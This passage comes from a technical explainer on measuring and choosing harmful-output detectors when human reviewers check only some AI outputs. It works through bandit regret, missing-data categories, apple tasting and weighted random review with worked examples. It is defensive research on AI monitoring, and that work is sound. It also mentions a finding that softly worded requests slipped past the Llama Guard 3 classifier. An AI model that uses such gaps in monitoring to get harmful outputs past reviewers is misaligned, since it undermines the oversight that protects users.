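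Lykouris and Weng criticise Meta's bandit for a different reason. They classify it as an "optimism-only" method, which sends a post to reviewers when the most favourable estimate suggests that reviewing that post is worthwhile. Such a method ignores how the verdict could improve decisions about later posts. This omission matters most when a platform also uses verdicts to decide which unreviewed posts to remove, as in their model. In Meta's one-armed version, unreviewed posts stay up.

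They also object that the bandit learns only the average harm of similar posts. For example, every post of one type might have a harm of 0, while half the posts of another type have a harm of 1 and the other half benefit users, with a harm of −1. Both types have an average harm of 0, but a reviewer can improve only the decisions about the mixed type. Leaving all the mixed posts up causes an average loss of 0.5 compared with perfect decisions, and so does removing them all.

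Lykouris and Weng support their criticism with proofs and simulations, not with data from Meta. To find out whether the bandit misses harmful posts in practice, Meta could have people review a random sample of the posts that the algorithm would not select for review. A tax authority can similarly audit some returns at random to learn what its targeted audits miss.

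## Do the bandit's guarantees survive?

The guarantees for UCB1 and similar algorithms assume that the operator observes the full reward in every round. If nobody reviews an output, its reward is *missing*. *Multi-armed Bandits with Missing Outcome* (Mahrooghi, Moradi and colleagues, 2024) applies the extensive statistical work on missing data to bandits. In its model, each round produces a reward, which the operator may not see, and some other fact, which is recorded. For detectors, a round can be a single output, and the recorded fact can be whether the detector flagged it. The effect on the guarantees depends on why the rewards are missing.

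### Why a verdict is missing

Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data, following a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (Mohan and Pearl, 2018) illustrates them with a school survey in which some students don't report their weight.

- Verdicts are *missing completely at random* if the chance of review has nothing to do with the output. This is the case if people read a random 1% of all outputs. In the survey, some students lose their questionnaires by accident.
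- Verdicts are *missing at random* if the chance of review depends only on recorded facts. For example, reviewers might read a random half of the flagged outputs and a random one in 1,000 of the unflagged ones. In the survey, teenagers refuse to answer more often, and the school has everyone's age on record.
- Verdicts are *missing not at random* if the chance of review depends on the truth even among outputs with identical records. This happens if reviewers skim the queue and open whatever looks worst to them, without noting why. In the survey, obese students keep quiet out of embarrassment.

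*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) points out that selective labels are "missing at random" as long as only observed facts determine which cases get a label. The term is confusing, since the chance of review can still vary enormously. Even reviewing the highest scores first fits the definition, because the operator has the scores on record. But a strict highest-first rule gives some outputs no chance of review, which is a separate problem.

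### What missing verdicts cost

If verdicts are missing completely at random, UCB1 only needs to skip the rounds without a verdict. Mahrooghi and colleagues prove that with review probability *r*, its regret is at most of order √(*KT* log *T* / *r*), and that every algorithm has regret of at least order √(*KT* / *r*) in some case. Reviewing 1% of outputs instead of all of them therefore makes both bounds ten times as large.

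If verdicts are only missing at random, the plain average of the observed rewards can be wrong. Mahrooghi and colleagues correct it by averaging the reviewed rewards within each recorded category and then weighting each average by the category's share of all outputs:

estimated reward = Σ (category's share × average reviewed reward in that category).

With a limited number of categories, this gives the same answer as inverse-probability weighting with estimated review probabilities.

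Suppose detectors A and B from the running example incur a loss of 10 for each miss and 1 for each false alarm, and reviewers read half of the flagged outputs and one in 1,000 unflagged ones.

| Per 100,000 outputs | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged outputs that reviewers read | 399 | 895 |
| False alarms among them | 99 | 495 |
| Unflagged outputs that reviewers read | 99 | 98 |
| Misses among them, on average | 0.4 | 0.2 |
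| Average cost per reviewed output | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Corrected cost per output | 0.042 | 0.030 |

Ordinary UCB1 uses the average over reviewed outputs, so it settles on A. B is better by 1,208 per 100,000 outputs, and the operator keeps losing at that rate, so the total loss grows in proportion to *T* (*linear regret*). The corrected estimate puts B ahead by the right amount.

The correction makes the estimates noisier, though. For each detector, Mahrooghi and colleagues define a factor

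*P* = Σ (category's share / review probability in that category).

When a detector handles *T* outputs, each category gets about *T* × share × review probability verdicts. The squared error of a category's average is inversely proportional to its number of verdicts. The estimate weights each average by the category's share, which multiplies the squared error by the square of the share. Each category's contribution is therefore proportional to share / (review probability × *T*). The total is proportional to *P*/*T*, so the estimate is about as precise as one from *T*/*P* fully observed rewards.

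If a detector flags 2% of outputs, and reviewers again read half of the flagged outputs and one in 1,000 of the others,

*P* = 0.02 / 0.5 + 0.98 / 0.001 ≈ 980.

Almost all of this comes from the unflagged outputs. The regret bound is of order √(*KT* log *T* × *S*), where *S* is the average of *P* over all the detectors, so the bound is about 31 times as large as with full review. A set of 100,000 outputs is equivalent to only about 102 fully reviewed outputs, although people have read 1,098 of them. If they had read 1,098 outputs chosen uniformly at random, *P* would be about 91 and the set would be equivalent to 1,098 fully reviewed outputs.

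This comparison makes prioritised review look worse than it is, because the bound treats verdicts in every category as equally unpredictable. In the running example, only 0.4% of A's unflagged outputs are harmful, so their verdicts vary little and the actual error would be smaller.

The theorem also applies only for "sufficiently large" *T*. The proof requires ln *T* to be more than 4 / (share × review probability²) in every category. For the unflagged outputs in this example, that threshold is about 4 million, so *T* would need more than a million digits. A better proof could probably relax this condition a lot, but this one gives no guarantee for a trial of realistic length.

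In practice, the algorithm would also need a much longer initial stage. It starts by trying each arm (ln *T*)² times, or about 133 times when *T* is 100,000. If reviewers check one in 1,000 unflagged outputs, the algorithm would usually finish this stage without a single verdict on an unflagged output.

### What happens if the algorithm ignores the records

In the running example, UCB1 fails because it doesn't use the record of which outputs were flagged. Mahrooghi and colleagues prove that any algorithm without access to such records has linear regret in at least one case where verdicts are missing at random. Their proof constructs two arms that look identical to the algorithm. Here is a small version with two recorded categories, X and Y, where every output in X earns 1 and every output in Y earns 0:

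| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs in X | 90% | 10% |
| Share of outputs in Y | 10% | 90% |
| Review probability in X | 10% | 90% |
| Review probability in Y | 90% | 10% |
| Average observed reward | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| True average reward | 0.9 | 0.1 |

For either arm, reviewers read 9% of all outputs from X and 9% from Y. The algorithm therefore receives a verdict in 18% of rounds, and half of these verdicts are 1. Because the verdicts don't distinguish the arms, an algorithm that treats both arms evenly loses an average of 0.4 per round forever. If the categories are recorded, the operator can see that arm 1 produces far more X, and the corrected estimates are 0.9 and 0.1.

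This example is contrived because the review rates have to balance exactly. The theorem shows only that an algorithm that ignores the records fails in some cases.

Mahrooghi and colleagues also ran simulations with 10 arms, five categories and 100,000 rounds. Ordinary UCB's regret grew almost linearly, while their corrected algorithm did much better. They attribute the difference to bias from the missing rewards, but their description of the simulation makes this doubtful. The average reward in each category was between 0 and 0.4, and the first arm received an extra 0.6 to make it the best. If it received this in all five categories, its observed average would tend towards at least 0.6 and every other arm's towards at most 0.4, whichever rewards were missing. The bias then could not have put the arms in the wrong order, so something else must have caused UCB's high regret.

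The review probabilities in this simulation were also between 80% and 100%, far higher than for unflagged AI outputs. The theorem provides stronger evidence than the simulation does that ignoring the records is dangerous.

### When no algorithm can succeed

Recorded categories help only if reviewers have judged some cases in each one. If they never read anything from a category, its review probability is zero and *P* is infinite. Mahrooghi and colleagues rule this out by assuming positivity. Mohan and Pearl explain that a condition like this is needed because, without some observed cases for every combination of recorded facts, the missing cases "can be arbitrary".

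A simple proof shows what this means for a bandit. Suppose reviewers read only the 500 highest-scoring flags of whichever detector is in charge each day. Suppose also that 200 of B's 800 catches have such low scores that reviewers never reach them, and that A doesn't flag them at all. Now compare two possible worlds:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The 200 outputs | Harmful | Harmless |
| Everything else | As in the running example | The same |
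| A's daily saving | 5,802 | 5,802 |
| B's daily saving | 7,010 | 4,810 |
| Better detector | B, by 1,208 | A, by 992 |

Nobody reads the 200 outputs in either world, whichever detector is in charge. The scores, flags and verdicts that the algorithm receives are therefore the same in both. Any algorithm, including one that chooses at random, must on average put A in charge on the same number of days in each world. Call that number *N*, out of *T* days. Then

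regret in world 1 = 1,208 × *N*,

regret in world 2 = 992 × (*T* − *N*).

These add up to at least 992 × *T*, so at least one is 496 × *T* or more. Every algorithm therefore has linear regret in at least one of the two worlds. Neither more data nor a larger bonus for uncertainty changes this.

*Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) proves a general version of this result. It calls a problem "hopeless" if no available action can distinguish between options that might each be the best, and shows that worst-case regret in such problems is linear.

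A review probability slightly above zero may not be enough. If reviewers read one in a million low-scoring flags, a trial with 100,000 such flags will probably produce no verdicts on them. *Learning on the Edge* (2022) proves that regret is still linear if the probability of observing some option is below roughly *K*³/*T*. An operator should therefore choose a review rate to suit the length of the trial.

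The unread share doesn't have to be large either. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* contains a two-worlds proof in which a gap of Δ between two arms can't be detected while a share 2Δ of the rewards has yet to arrive. If those rewards never arrive, a gap of 0.05 can stay hidden with only 10% of rewards missing.

Delayed verdicts can cause permanent losses even if they all eventually arrive. In one simulation in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions*, the best arm's successes and the other arms' failures arrived 5,000 rounds late. UCB favoured the worse arms at first and never made up the loss. Successive elimination, which permanently drops an arm once it looks worse than another, dropped the best arm and had linear regret. Retiring a detector early is therefore risky when verdicts arrive late.

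Without verdicts, the operator can rule out one of the two worlds only by making an assumption. *Sequential Learning without Feedback* (Hanawal, Szepesvari and Saligrama, 2016) studies a sequence of tests, such as airport scanners, in which nobody ever learns the right answer. It shows that no algorithm can avoid linear regret in general, but that one can if the tests have *strong dominance*, which means that whenever one test is right, every later and more expensive test is right too. The rate at which two tests disagree then equals the difference between their error rates, and the operator can measure disagreement without any verdicts.

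Real classifiers only approximate strong dominance. On a diabetes dataset, Hanawal and colleagues found error rates of 32% for a cheap classifier and 23% for an expensive one. In 6.5% of all cases, the expensive one was wrong although the cheap one was right. The two therefore disagreed in 22% of cases, and an operator who assumed strong dominance would take that disagreement rate as the improvement in accuracy, estimating 22 percentage points instead of 9. Hanawal and colleagues also give a weaker condition, which requires only that disagreement rates and costs together identify the right choice.

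Detectors A and B are far from satisfying strong dominance. They have 90 false alarms and 500 correct detections in common, so B is wrong on 1,000 outputs that A gets right, flagging 900 harmless ones and missing 100 harmful ones.

### When the ordinary guarantee holds

The operator can avoid most of these problems by choosing a reward that doesn't require verdicts on unflagged outputs. The reward based on relative cost does this. UCB1's ordinary guarantee then holds under these conditions:

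- Reviewers read all of the flags from the detector in charge, or a random sample of them that the operator scales up correctly.
- The reward depends only on flags.
- The detectors face comparable traffic, for instance because the operator assigns outputs to them at random.

The operator also has to rescale the rewards to between 0 and 1, or increase the bonus to match their actual range. Reviewers' verdicts must be correct, and each detector's average reward must stay the same over time.

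Under this reward, the operator knows that an unflagged output earns 0 without anyone reading it. In the earlier example, the review probability of 0.001 for unflagged outputs effectively becomes 1, and

*P* = 0.02 / 0.5 + 0.98 / 1 = 1.02.

The missing verdicts then add about 1% to the regret bound, instead of making it 31 times as large. The change of reward doesn't affect the regret, which depends only on differences between detectors.

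Correct scaling matters even when reviewers choose flags at random. Suppose they read a random 500 flags a day from the detector in use, which is 63% of A's flags but only 28% of B's. The total reward from reviewed flags averages 3,635 for A and 1,958 for B, so UCB1 would choose A. Dividing each total by the share of flags reviewed gives 5,802 for A and 7,010 for B, which makes B the better choice. Using the average reward per reviewed flag would also favour A, because it ignores how many flags each detector raises.

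### When reviewers use their own judgement

Reviewers may choose which flags to read instead of following a random list, and the guarantee can then fail even if they read plenty of flags from both detectors. Suppose they read half of each detector's flags. Detector A attaches a short explanation to each flag, and reviewers use it to pick the more serious cases, so they read 60% of A's harmful flags. Detector B gives only a score, and reviewers choose among its flags more or less at random.

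Reviewers then confirm 360 catches and 39 false alarms for A. The operator doubles these numbers and estimates that A saves 7,122, although the true figure is 5,802. Its estimate for B, 7,010, is correct, so A appears slightly better. If the operator had recorded the features of the explanations that reviewers used, it could have treated the verdicts as missing at random and corrected for the difference.

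The operator can't detect this problem from the verdicts alone. Mohan and Pearl prove that if only one variable has missing values, as with reviewers' verdicts, no test can show whether those values are missing at random. The operator therefore has to know or control how reviewers choose cases.

Courts have the same difficulty. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that when unrecorded factors affect human decisions, labels are missing not at random, and correcting for recorded facts isn't enough. When a decision-maker such as a judge knows more than the records contain, Liu and colleagues derive only a range of possible values for an algorithm's performance. To get a single value, they assume that labels are missing at random given the records and that every kind of case has a review probability safely above zero.

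Mahrooghi and colleagues offer an algorithm for verdicts that are missing not at random, but it requires the operator to record something related to harm that doesn't affect review in any other way. A second detector could provide this if reviewers never see its results.

Suppose a queue contains 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful. Reviewers open half of the harmful ones and a tenth of the harmless ones. The hidden detector flags 80% of the harmful outputs and 10% of the harmless ones.

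| | Hidden detector flags | Hidden detector doesn't flag |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed and harmful | 40 | 10 |
| Reviewed and harmless | 9 | 81 |
| Unreviewed | 121 | 739 |

Let *x* be the number of unreviewed harmful outputs for each reviewed one, and *y* the same ratio for harmless outputs. If the hidden detector's flags have no separate connection to review, these ratios are the same in both columns:

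40*x* + 9*y* = 121,

10*x* + 81*y* = 739.

The solution is *x* = 1 and *y* = 9, so there are 50 unreviewed harmful outputs. Adding the 50 that reviewers found gives the correct total of 100.

The assumption behind this is strong. If reviewers and the hidden detector are both more likely to pick out explicit wording, reviewers will open a larger share of the harmful outputs that the detector flags than of those it misses. Suppose they open 60% of the flagged harmful outputs and 10% of the rest, again 50 in total. The same method then estimates only 81 harmful outputs. Karne's finding that detectors tend to miss the same indirect requests makes such overlap plausible, although that study didn't test human reviewers.

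The hidden detector must also separate harmful from harmless outputs well. If it flags both at similar rates, the two equations become almost the same, and small random errors in the counts change the answer a lot. Mahrooghi and colleagues therefore assume a limit on how close the equations can be.

Even with these assumptions, the bound gets much worse when review is rare. It can grow in proportion to 1/*r*^(3/2), where *r* is now the lowest review probability for any true outcome. When verdicts are missing completely at random, it grows in proportion to 1/√*r*. At a review probability of 1%, the first factor is 1,000 and the second is 10. Mahrooghi and colleagues don't prove that the larger factor is unavoidable, and their simulation used review probabilities of at least 50%.

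Mohan and Pearl mention the more direct remedy of following up a random sample of the missing cases. An operator would choose some unreviewed outputs at random and require people to read them.

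## How fast can any method learn when labels come only with flags or at a price?

The regret bounds in the previous section didn't count the time reviewers spend reading extra outputs. How fast an operator can learn depends on what it gives up for each label. If reviewers already read every flagged output, those outputs get labels without extra work, and unflagged outputs get none. If flags block outputs automatically, the operator may have to pay for each label separately. Mathematicians have proved how regret grows in both situations, but only for simplified problems, not for real detectors.

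### Apple tasting

*Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) introduced the problem in which labels come only with flags. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (Grant and Leslie, 2021) explains the name with a worker at a packaging plant who decides which apples to taste by looking at them. The worker learns whether an apple is rotten only by tasting it. The plant can't sell a good apple once it has been tasted, but a rotten apple that isn't tasted goes to market. Tasting corresponds to flagging an output, and a rotten apple to a harmful output.

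The learner decides about one output at a time, using a set of candidate rules, each of which can be a detector with its threshold. Suppose an operator has ten detectors and knows that one of them is always right, but not which. It can flag every output that any remaining detector flags, and drop a detector as soon as a reviewer finds that it was wrong. The operator then never misses a harmful output, and each false alarm eliminates at least one detector, so it makes at most nine mistakes, however many outputs it sees.

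Infinite sets of rules can be harder to learn. Suppose there are 100 kinds of output, with 100 outputs of each kind, and at most one kind is harmful. Flagging one output of each kind can cause 100 false alarms. Flagging nothing results in 100 misses if one of the kinds is harmful. If *T* outputs are divided into √*T* kinds of √*T* outputs each, both numbers are √*T*.

Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) prove in *Apple Tasting* that when one rule is always right (the *realizable* case), the expected number of mistakes either stays constant, grows as √*T* or grows in proportion to *T*, depending on the set of rules. A learner that sees every label faces only the constant and linear rates. The linear rate applies, for example, if an output is harmful whenever its score exceeds an unknown cut-off on a continuous scale. An opponent can keep sending scores from the middle of the range still in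 doubt, so the learner does no better than guessing.

The √*T* rate comes from a conversion by Helmbold and colleagues. Take a learner that would make at most *M*₊ false alarms and *M*₋ misses if it saw every label. Whenever it wants to leave an output unflagged, flag the output anyway with probability √(*M*₋/*T*). These random flags add at most √(*TM*₋) false alarms. The learner corrects itself only when a random flag reveals a miss, which takes about √(*T*/*M*₋) misses on average. It needs at most *M*₋ corrections, so it makes at most about √(*TM*₋) misses. The total is at most

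*M*₊ + 2√(*TM*₋).

With 10,000 outputs, *M*₊ = 10 and *M*₋ = 4, the learner flags 2% of the outputs it would otherwise pass and makes at most 410 mistakes on average.

### When no detector is always right

Real detectors all make mistakes, so the learner can only try to do about as well as the best one. This is the *agnostic* case. For *N* detectors, Raman and colleagues give an algorithm called EXP4.AT, which runs every detector on every output and keeps a weight for each:

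1. It flags the output with a probability close to the total weight of the detectors that flag it, but never below a small minimum η.
2. If it flags the output, a reviewer reveals the truth. The algorithm then charges each detector that was wrong 1 divided by the probability of the flag.
3. It lowers the weights of the detectors it charged.

With η = √(ln *N* / 2*T*), the algorithm's expected number of mistakes exceeds the best detector's by at most 3√(*T* ln *N*).

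This bound weights a miss and a false alarm equally. If a miss has a loss of 10 and a false alarm a loss of 1, the same proof gives a bound ten times as large. For detectors A and B from the running example, the larger bound is about 7,900 after one day of 100,000 outputs. Using A all day would add only 1,208 to the loss from using B, so the bound is not yet useful. After 100 days the bound is about 79,000, which is less than the 120,800 that always using A would add.

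The minimum probability η is then only about 0.02%. Outputs that neither detector flags still cancel out of the comparison, so the minimum matters only when just one detector flags an output and the algorithm has reduced that detector's weight to almost zero.

Randomness matters because an opponent can exploit a learner whose choices are predictable, as Chase and Mehalel (2024) describe in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*. Suppose ten detectors judge 10,000 outputs in ten blocks of 1,000. In each block, a different detector flags everything and the others flag nothing, and reviewers find every output they read harmless. If the learner flags at least 100 outputs in every block, it may make 1,000 false alarms. If it flags fewer than 100 in some block, the opponent can make all the unflagged outputs in that block harmful. The learner then has more than 900 misses, while that block's detector has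 made fewer than 100 mistakes. The EXP4.AT bound for the same case is about 555 mistakes, because the opponent can't predict which outputs the algorithm will flag.

### Choosing what to look at next

In ordinary apple tasting, outputs arrive in an order the learner can't control. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, study a learner that receives all *n* outputs at the start and picks the order. They prove that when one rule is always right, regret has four possible rates: constant, growing but no faster than log *n*, about √*n*, and linear. When no rule is always right, regret is either about √*n* or linear.

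The cut-off example is easy if the learner can choose the order in which it handles the outputs. It flags outputs from the highest score down until it finds a harmless one, then leaves the rest unflagged, so it makes at most one mistake. This is the best case for reviewing the highest scores first, but it requires a score that separates harmful from harmless outputs perfectly. One in five of B's top 500 flags is harmless, so on B's flags the learner would usually stop within the first ten.

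Choosing the order hardly helps in the example with 100 kinds of output. Devale and colleagues prove that an opponent can still force at least 66 mistakes on average. They also show that when every rule is sometimes wrong, choosing the order can't improve much on the √*n* rate.

Their setting resembles a fixed backlog, such as one day's outputs that reviewers work through the next morning, whereas a real queue keeps receiving new outputs. The learner can also flag any number of items, with each false alarm counting as one mistake, but reviewers have limited time. The results therefore don't show how an operator with 500 reviews a day should allocate those reviews.

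One of their algorithms flags a random sample of items and uses the verdicts to classify the others. With 10,000 items and rules as simple as a single cut-off, it flags 100 items. If the opponent has to fix the labels in advance, the algorithm then makes at most 201 mistakes on average.

### Why a doubtful output may be worth flagging

Flagging an output can be worthwhile even if it is probably harmless. Suppose a new kind of output will appear 1,000 times, and the operator thinks there is a 5% chance that all 1,000 are harmful and a 95% chance that all are harmless. With the usual costs, leaving the first one unflagged has an expected cost of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, and flagging it has an expected cost of 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. An operator that considers only the first output therefore does not flag it. But if it reasons the same way all 1,000 times, its total expected cost is 500. Flagging the first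 output has an expected cost of 0.95 and shows whether the other 999 are harmful.

Grant and Leslie make the same point about card fraud, where a company has to investigate enough payments to learn what fraud looks like. They recommend Thompson sampling, which here means randomly drawing a model of which outputs are harmful. The algorithm flags an output if flagging has the lower expected loss under the drawn model. Because the draw is random, it sometimes flags outputs that may or may not be harmful. If the chance of harm follows a logistic model with *d* features, the algorithm's regret, averaged over the models the operator considered plausible at the start, is at most of order √(*dT* log *T*).

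### When every label has a price

In *bandits with paid observations*, the learner picks an arm and can also pay a fixed price to see rewards. The total to minimise is the regret plus the money spent on labels. According to Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini (2025), in *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations*, Seldin and colleagues introduced this problem in 2014 and proved that the total grows as *T*^(2/3) in the worst case. Tsuchiya and Ito (2024), in *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning*, give a bound of order

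(*cK* log *K*)^(1/3) × *T*^(2/3) + √(*T* log *K*),

where *c* is the price of a label and *K* the number of arms.

The exponent comes from a balance between two costs. If the operator buys labels for a random share γ of its outputs, it pays *c*γ*T*. As in the previous section, where verdicts were missing completely at random, its regret is about √(*T*/γ), leaving out constants and the number of detectors. Here are the two costs for a million outputs and a price of 1:

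| Share of outputs labelled | Cost of labels | Regret | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 31,600 | 32,600 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 3,200 | 103,200 |

The costs are equal when γ = 1/(*c*^(2/3) × *T*^(1/3)), and each is then *c*^(1/3) × *T*^(2/3). The total cost is lowest at a slightly lower share, but that minimum grows at the same rate. With 1,000 times as much traffic, the operator should label about a tenth of the share it labels now, and its total cost rises 100-fold.

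This is a worst case. If one detector is better by a fixed gap Δ, the operator eventually becomes confident and can almost stop buying labels, so the total grows only with log *T*. Detecting the gap takes about 1/Δ² labels, and using the wrong detector throughout adds Δ × *T* to the total. For a million outputs, the hardest gap is about 0.01, where both quantities equal 10,000.

*Label-efficient prediction* replaces the price with a fixed budget of *m* labels. The labelled share is then *m*/*T*, and the same formula gives a regret of about *T*/√*m*, or 1/√*m* per output. With fifty reviews a week, or 2,600 a year, the regret is about 0.02 per output. That guarantee is useless if prevalence is 0.1%, because a detector that never flags anything is wrong on only 0.001 of outputs. The formula is pessimistic for rare harm, but it illustrates why a small random sample of all traffic may provide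 little evidence about which detector is better.

Apple tasting has a lower rate because uncertainty about the detectors leads to flags, which produce labels. When two detectors disagree about an output, one of them flags it, and an algorithm that has not yet learned which is more accurate will often flag it too. Flagging also adds no loss when the output turns out to be harmful. When labels have a price, the operator pays for each one whether or not the output is harmful.

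Priced labels don't always lead to the *T*^(2/3) rate, however. *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2025) considers a hospital that can test a patient or guess from symptoms, and must keep its error rate below a limit. Even if the hospital knew the true risks, it would have to test patients with ambiguous symptoms, who make up a constant share of the total. The hospital also learns about the risks from these tests, so it needs only about √*T* more tests than if it had known the risks from the start. An operator whose policy already requires people to review borderline outputs may have a similar advantage.

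### Easy, hard and hopeless problems

Both problems are examples of *partial monitoring*, a framework that specifies the loss from each action and what the learner sees after taking it. Grant and Leslie explain that, with finitely many actions and outcomes, every such problem is trivial, easy, hard or hopeless. The worst-case regret doesn't grow in trivial problems. It grows as √*T* in easy ones, *T*^(2/3) in hard ones and *T* in hopeless ones.

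A problem is easy if the learner can compare the actions that might be best by taking only those actions. It is hard if the learner must sometimes take an action it knows to be worse, just for the information. In a hopeless problem, such as the two worlds in the previous section, no action provides it. A single decision, whether to flag an output, can belong to any of these three classes depending on the review rule:

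| Review rule | How the operator learns the truth | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers read every flag | By flagging, which may be the best action anyway | Easy |
| Flags block without review, but the operator can buy a verdict afterwards | By paying for a verdict that comes too late to change the decision | Hard |
| Flags block without review, and nobody checks | It can't | Hopeless |

If the verdict in the second row came in time to change the decision, it might be worth buying for that decision alone. With the usual costs, this is true for some outputs if the price is below about 0.91, and the problem then becomes easy. The same applies to the hospital's ambiguous patients.

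### Rewards that are visible but biased

Sometimes the operator sees a reward in every round, but the reward is biased. In *The price of unfairness in linear bandits with biased feedback*, Gaucher, Carpentier and Giraud (2022) study arms, such as job candidates, that belong to two groups. An evaluator adds an unknown constant to the scores of one group and subtracts it from the scores of the other. If the arms are detectors, one group might attach an explanation to each flag while the other does not.

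In a simplified example, detector A attaches explanations and appears to earn 0.70, while detector B doesn't and appears to earn 0.60. Two weak detectors, C and D, are identical except that C attaches explanations, yet C appears to earn 0.40 and D 0.20. The bias must therefore be 0.10 in each direction, so A really earns 0.60 and B earns 0.70. An ordinary bandit algorithm would settle on A and lose 0.10 in every round.

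The operator has to keep using C and D to find the bias, although it knows that both are bad. After *N* such rounds, its estimate of the bias is off by about 1/√*N*, which could add a loss of *T*/√*N* over the whole period. Balancing this against the loss from the *N* rounds gives *T*^(2/3) again. Gaucher and colleagues prove this rate, up to a logarithmic factor, and show that for some sets of arms no algorithm can do much better. If all the good detectors are in one group, though, the bias raises or lowers them equally and the problem is no harder than usual.

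The bias can also depend on the algorithm's past choices. Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann (2025), in *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback*, model a company whose new employees join the hiring committee and prefer candidates like themselves. The more often the company picks a group, the better that group appears. In one version, the apparent reward is the true reward multiplied by the group's share of past choices. If the true rewards are 0.4 for group A and 0.6 for group B, but the company has picked A in 90% of rounds, the apparent rewards are 0.36 for A and 0.06 for B.

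Faw and colleagues prove that UCB can have linear regret in this model. Dividing each reward by the share to correct it works poorly even if the operator knows the formula, since a share of 1% multiplies the variance by 10,000. A better method uses the remaining arms in turn and drops one only when it is clearly worse. The shares then stay nearly equal, so A and B appear to earn about 0.2 and 0.3, which is the right order. With enough rounds, this method has logarithmic regret, even though the operator never observes a true reward.

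It works because the same formula applies to every arm. If the bias comes only from reviewers trusting the detector they know best, equal turns might remove it. Equal turns don't remove the bias that comes from reading only the highest scores, as the running example showed.

### Matching review policies to rates

In the table, "exact" means that an operator could meet the theorem's assumptions, provided that reviewers make no mistakes and verdicts arrive promptly.

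| Review policy | Closest problem | Worst-case rate | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers read every flag, and all detectors run on all traffic | Apple tasting | √*T* | Exact |
| Reviewers choose the order in which they work through a fixed backlog | Self-directed apple tasting | About √*n* | Analogy, because reviewers have limited time and new outputs keep arriving |
| Flags block automatically, and the operator pays for reviews of random outputs | Paid observations | *T*^(2/3), including the cost of labels | Exact if each review has a fixed price |
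| Reviewers read a fixed number of random outputs | Label-efficient prediction | *T*/√*m* | Exact, but of little use when harm is rare |
| People must review all borderline outputs | Testing under an error limit | About √*T* extra reviews | Analogy, because the proof assumes a logistic model of risk |
| Reviewers favour one type of detector by a constant amount | Linear bandits with a group bias | *T*^(2/3) | Analogy, because real favouritism probably varies from case to case |
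| Reviewers favour the detector they see most often | Affinity bandits | Linear for UCB, about √*T* for taking turns | Analogy |
| Flags block automatically, and reviewers never reach the low-scoring ones | Hopeless partial monitoring | *T* | Exact if the unread flags could change which detector is best |

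## How can random review and weighting correct the estimates?

An operator can avoid the hopeless case by giving every flag some chance of review and recording that chance. The operator then gives more weight in the estimates to verdicts on flags that were less likely to be reviewed. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses similar weights to estimate unpaid tax, and Pinterest uses them to measure harmful content every day.

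### Weighting each verdict

Let *y*_i be the value of output *i*, for example 10 points for a catch and −1 for a false alarm, and let π_i be its review probability. Horvitz and Thompson published this estimator in 1952:

estimated total = Σ *y*_i / π_i, summed over the reviewed outputs.

In *inverse-probability weighting*, a reviewed output that had a one in four chance of review counts four times, once for itself and three times for similar outputs that nobody read.

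To see why the estimate is unbiased, let *R*_i be 1 if reviewers read output *i* and 0 if they don't. The estimate is then the sum of *R*_i × *y*_i / π_i over all outputs. Only *R*_i is random, and its expected value is π_i, so

E[estimated total] = Σ π_i × *y*_i / π_i = Σ *y*_i,

which is the true total. The proof needs positivity and correct probabilities, but it doesn't matter which outputs are harmful or how good the detector's scores are.

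The operator should therefore choose cases with a random number generator. If reviewers skip some of the selected flags, the recorded probabilities are wrong and the bias can return. Weights can't fix every part of a moderation system. *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms* (Leipus, 2026) reports simulations in which sampling that targeted risky items reduced the variance a lot, but could add bias when the classifier's error rates or thresholds didn't suit the true prevalence.

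### Ranking detectors is cheap, measuring recall is expensive

In the running example, suppose reviewers read a random 500 of each detector's daily flags. As shown earlier, scaling up the verdicts then gives the right totals on average. The operator also needs to know how far off a single day's estimate is likely to be.

If reviewers read *n* of *N* outputs and a share *p* of the *N* are harmful, the standard error of the estimated number is

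*N* × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × (*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1)].

| Quantity | Outputs reviewed | True number | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's catches | 500 of 798 flags | 600 | 9 |
| B's catches | 500 of 1,790 flags | 800 | 34 |
| B's misses | 500 of 98,210 unflagged outputs | 200 | about 200 |

The first two rows are enough to rank the detectors. A detector's saving is 11 × catches − flags, and the standard error of the difference in savings is about 386. The true difference is 1,208, so the operator would get the order wrong only about once in 1,000 such comparisons. Reading the 500 highest-scoring cases takes the same amount of work but gets the order wrong every time.

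The third row is much less useful. Reviewers find an average of one harmful output among 500 unflagged ones. About 36% of the time they find none, which makes B's estimated recall 100%. If they find one, the estimate is 80%, and if they find two, it is 67%. To estimate B's recall to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, they would have to read about 19,000 random unflagged outputs, or 500 a day for 39 days.

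Karne shows that a benchmark can be misleading, though it would take less work. The classifier Llama Guard 3 looked acceptable on a standard set of harmful requests, but it let through 19 of every 20 softly worded requests that the target model answered.

### Using scores to choose the sample

Reviewers can get more from the same number of reviews if the operator first sorts outputs into *strata*, or groups with similar scores, and samples at random within each. It then weights each stratum's harmful share by the stratum's size. The error is smallest when the number of reviews in each stratum is proportional to

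stratum size × √[*p*(1 − *p*)],

where *p* is now the harmful share in that stratum.

Suppose that 160 of B's 200 misses are among the 5,000 unflagged outputs that scored just below its threshold. The best division of 500 reviews is then 157 from those 5,000 and 343 from the other 93,210. This reduces the standard error from about 200 to 126. A uniform random sample of all unflagged outputs would need about 1,240 reviews to match that. More than two thirds of the remaining variance comes from the 40 misses with low scores, because each one found counts as 272 misses.

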